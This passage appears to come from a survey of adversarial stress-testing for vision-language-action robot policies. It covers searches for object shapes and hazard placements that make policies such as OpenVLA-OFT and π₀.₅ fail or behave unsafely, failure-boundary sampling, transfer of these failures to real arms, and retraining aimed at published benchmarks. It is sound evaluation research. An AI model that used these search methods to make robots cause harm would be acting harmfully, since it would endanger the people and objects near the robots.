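A search could also combine alterations. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of alterations drawn from six kinds. If the effects were independent, a policy that kept 60 percent of its successes under one alteration and 80 percent under another would keep 48 percent under both. Under the pairs tested, OpenVLA-OFT consistently kept fewer successes than independence would predict. A list of tests that each change one thing will therefore tend to miss the most harmful scenes.

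### Object shapes that defeat a policy

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search for object shapes that a policy cannot handle. Red teaming means looking for a system's failures as an opponent would. A person or an AI model picks a few points on the object's surface, and a program moves these points and bends the rest of the surface smoothly to match. The program uses a search much like the evolutionary one described earlier to find the shapes with the lowest success in simulation. Across 22 household objects, the search reduced a grasping policy's success rate by an average of 76 percent of its original value.

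The researchers also attacked two policies that push a plug into a socket. One works from measured positions and succeeded 96 percent of the time with the normal plug. The other also uses a three-dimensional scan and succeeded 86 percent of the time. The table gives the relative drop that the search caused and, calculated from it, the approximate success rate that remained:

| How the search chose shapes | Measured positions: drop | Success left | With scan: drop | Success left |
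|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model picks the points | 67% | 31% | 78% | 19% |
| Person picks the points | 74% | 25% | 72% | 24% |
| Person picks the points, small changes only | 61% | 38% | 43% | 49% |

The first policy keeps more of its success when an AI model picks the points, the two are about equal when a person picks them, and the second does better when only small changes are allowed. Which policy does better depends on which shapes the search may try, so the results do not support a ranking, and Goel and colleagues did not intend one.

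### Hazards in the robot's path

A successful rollout can still include clumsy or dangerous movements. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollout that the benchmark counted as a success even though π₀.₅ dropped a bowl and picked it up again.

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for unsafe behaviour. Its program adds one hazardous or fragile object to a LIBERO scene, close to where the gripper usually moves. If the policy does not produce the intended collision or grasp, the program moves the object about a centimetre towards the nearest relevant point on the gripper's path and tries again, up to ten times. The instruction stays the same and the task remains possible.

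Of the searched tests described here, this one comes closest to a fair ranking. Six policies faced the same kinds of scene with the same limit on search steps:

| Policy | Standard success | Unsafe behaviour found | Task success with the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 64.9% | 39.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 90.5% | 44.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.3% | 89.9% | 48.4% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 98.5% | 91.6% | 45.3% |
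| π₀ | 94.2% | 93.2% | 54.6% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.8% | 95.5% | 62.1% |

In each of the three pairs of related policies, the one with higher standard success behaved unsafely more often. Zhang and colleagues call this a trade-off between performance and safety. Across all six policies, however, the rank correlation between standard success and safety is −0.09, and it is 0.6 without OpenVLA.

OpenVLA may look safe only because it often fails before it can do harm. When a single contact counted as unsafe, its rate of unsafe outcomes was more than 90 percent, about as bad as the other policies'. When the harm required two events in sequence, its rate was below 30 percent, compared with 70 percent or more for the others. The parked car that never loses any return under attack ranked well for much the same reason.

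The differences among the other five are small, and the search may not have worked equally well for each. The search stops at the first unsafe act, so it does not look for the position that causes one most reliably. When the researchers ran the finished scenes again, π₀.₅ behaved unsafely in 59.3 percent of single trials in scenes found by searching against π₀.₅, but in 65.4 percent in scenes found by searching against OpenVLA. As in the earlier example of swapped attackers, this suggests that a longer search against π₀.₅ would find scenes that cause unsafe behavior more often.

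### Sampling where failures begin

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, looks for the boundary between success and failure instead of the worst case. The program first spreads 20,000 rollouts evenly over conditions such as friction and the object's weight, using two robot arms. For one of the arms, it then runs another 10,000 rollouts in the ranges where between 30 and 70 percent succeeded. The results give a formula for the friction coefficient μ at which that arm succeeds half the time with an object of m kilograms:

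μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

A 0.1-kilogram object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43, and a 1-kilogram object needs 0.82. Comparing two policies by such boundaries would be similar to comparing them by the smallest disturbance that makes each one fail. But Kim used the method only on a scripted controller, and the extra rollouts improved the fitted risk model modestly. The probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random failure than to a random success rose from 75.4 to 78.0 percent.

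Kim tested seven learned policies separately, on a fixed list of 68 industrial scenes. All seven failed every scene, while the scripted controller succeeded in all of them. One of the seven was a version of GR00T N1.6 that had succeeded in 97.65 percent of rollouts on LIBERO's Spatial suite. Kim still ranks the policies, using a score that also rewards short runs and avoiding collisions. The GR00T policy scored 49 out of 100 although it never grasped an object.

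The scripted controller's success shows that the tasks are possible, but it does not rule out a fault in how images and commands passed between the new simulator and the learned policies. Kim suspects a mismatch in movement scale for one of the seven policies.

### From simulation to real robots

Some failures found in simulation also occur on real robots. Goel and colleagues printed two of the plug shapes that had made the first insertion policy fail and ran 40 trials with each on a real arm. Success fell from 90 percent with the normal plug to 22.5 percent with one shape and 55 percent with the other. In simulation, it fell from 96 percent to 25 and 45 percent. In 20 trials with each object, the grasping policy's success fell from 80 to 30 percent with a printed bottle and from 90 to 35 percent with a printed screwdriver.

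Zhang and colleagues placed a knife on the object that a real arm was supposed to pick up, or cups along the arm's path. π₀ and π₀.₅ had succeeded in more than 90 percent of ordinary trials, but with these hazards present, the arm grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80 percent of trials. The result shows that this kind of failure occurs on a real robot, but it is weaker evidence about the exact positions that the search found in simulation.

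Whether rankings transfer from simulation to hardware is much less certain. Neither of these studies used failures found by search to rank policies both in simulation and on hardware. Ide and colleagues compared real-robot rankings with rankings from SimplerEnv, a simulator for policies that also run on real arms, but did not search for each policy's worst case. Testing new object placements revealed more failures, but success at those placements agreed with the real-robot ranking exactly as well as the standard score did.

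How often a policy should receive new images can differ between simulators. In LIBERO, most policies did better when they received new images more often. In SimplerEnv, X-VLA on one type of arm never succeeded when it received new images every five movements, but succeeded 94 percent of the time when it received them every 30 movements.

### Training for a published test

Once a stress test is public, developers can prepare for it. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with the same kinds of alteration as their benchmark, LIBERO-Plus. Its overall score on the benchmark rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent, and its score with changed cameras rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. Developers can also prepare without training on altered scenes. Higham and colleagues note that the designers of the VLANeXt policy tried many designs and chose the one that did best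 on LIBERO-Plus.

A policy's total score on LIBERO-Plus does not show whether it received extra training. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, which scored 96.75 percent on the standard test, reached 80.03 percent on LIBERO-Plus without extra training, about the same as the retrained OpenVLA-OFT.

LIBERO-RIG is a better check because it includes faults that LIBERO-Plus lacks. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus with the ordinary version. The LIBERO-Plus training raised success from 59 to 79 percent when the fixed camera had moved and from 70 to 87 percent when it had turned. The two versions differed by less than two percentage points on the eight faults that did not involve this camera.

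This training still has practical value, since people bump cameras. Some of the benefit may extend to other changes. In Ide and colleagues' test with moved objects, the SmolVLA trained on LIBERO-Plus succeeded in 61.0 percent of rollouts, compared with 36.9 percent for the original. But the retrained version was more easily disturbed by irrelevant text. Adding two ordinary words to the standard instructions lowered its success rate by 76 percentage points, compared with 32 for the original.

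Training for the standard test can also make a policy less robust without lowering its score on that test. After Ide and colleagues trained π₀.₅ further on one LIBERO task, it still succeeded in every standard rollout, but its success rate at new placements fell from 93.3 to 34.7 percent.

A search for each policy's failures is harder to prepare for, because it can produce new cases after training ends. Goel and colleagues retrained the first insertion policy on each of the two plug shapes that had caused it to fail. On the real arm, success rose from 22.5 to 90 percent with one shape and from 55 to 82.5 percent with the other. These tests used the same shapes as the retraining, not shapes found by a new search. With a fixed benchmark, testers can keep some kinds of alteration unpublished. Using new examples of a published kind is a weaker safeguard, because the policy trained on LIBERO-Plus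 also did better with the new camera positions in LIBERO-RIG.
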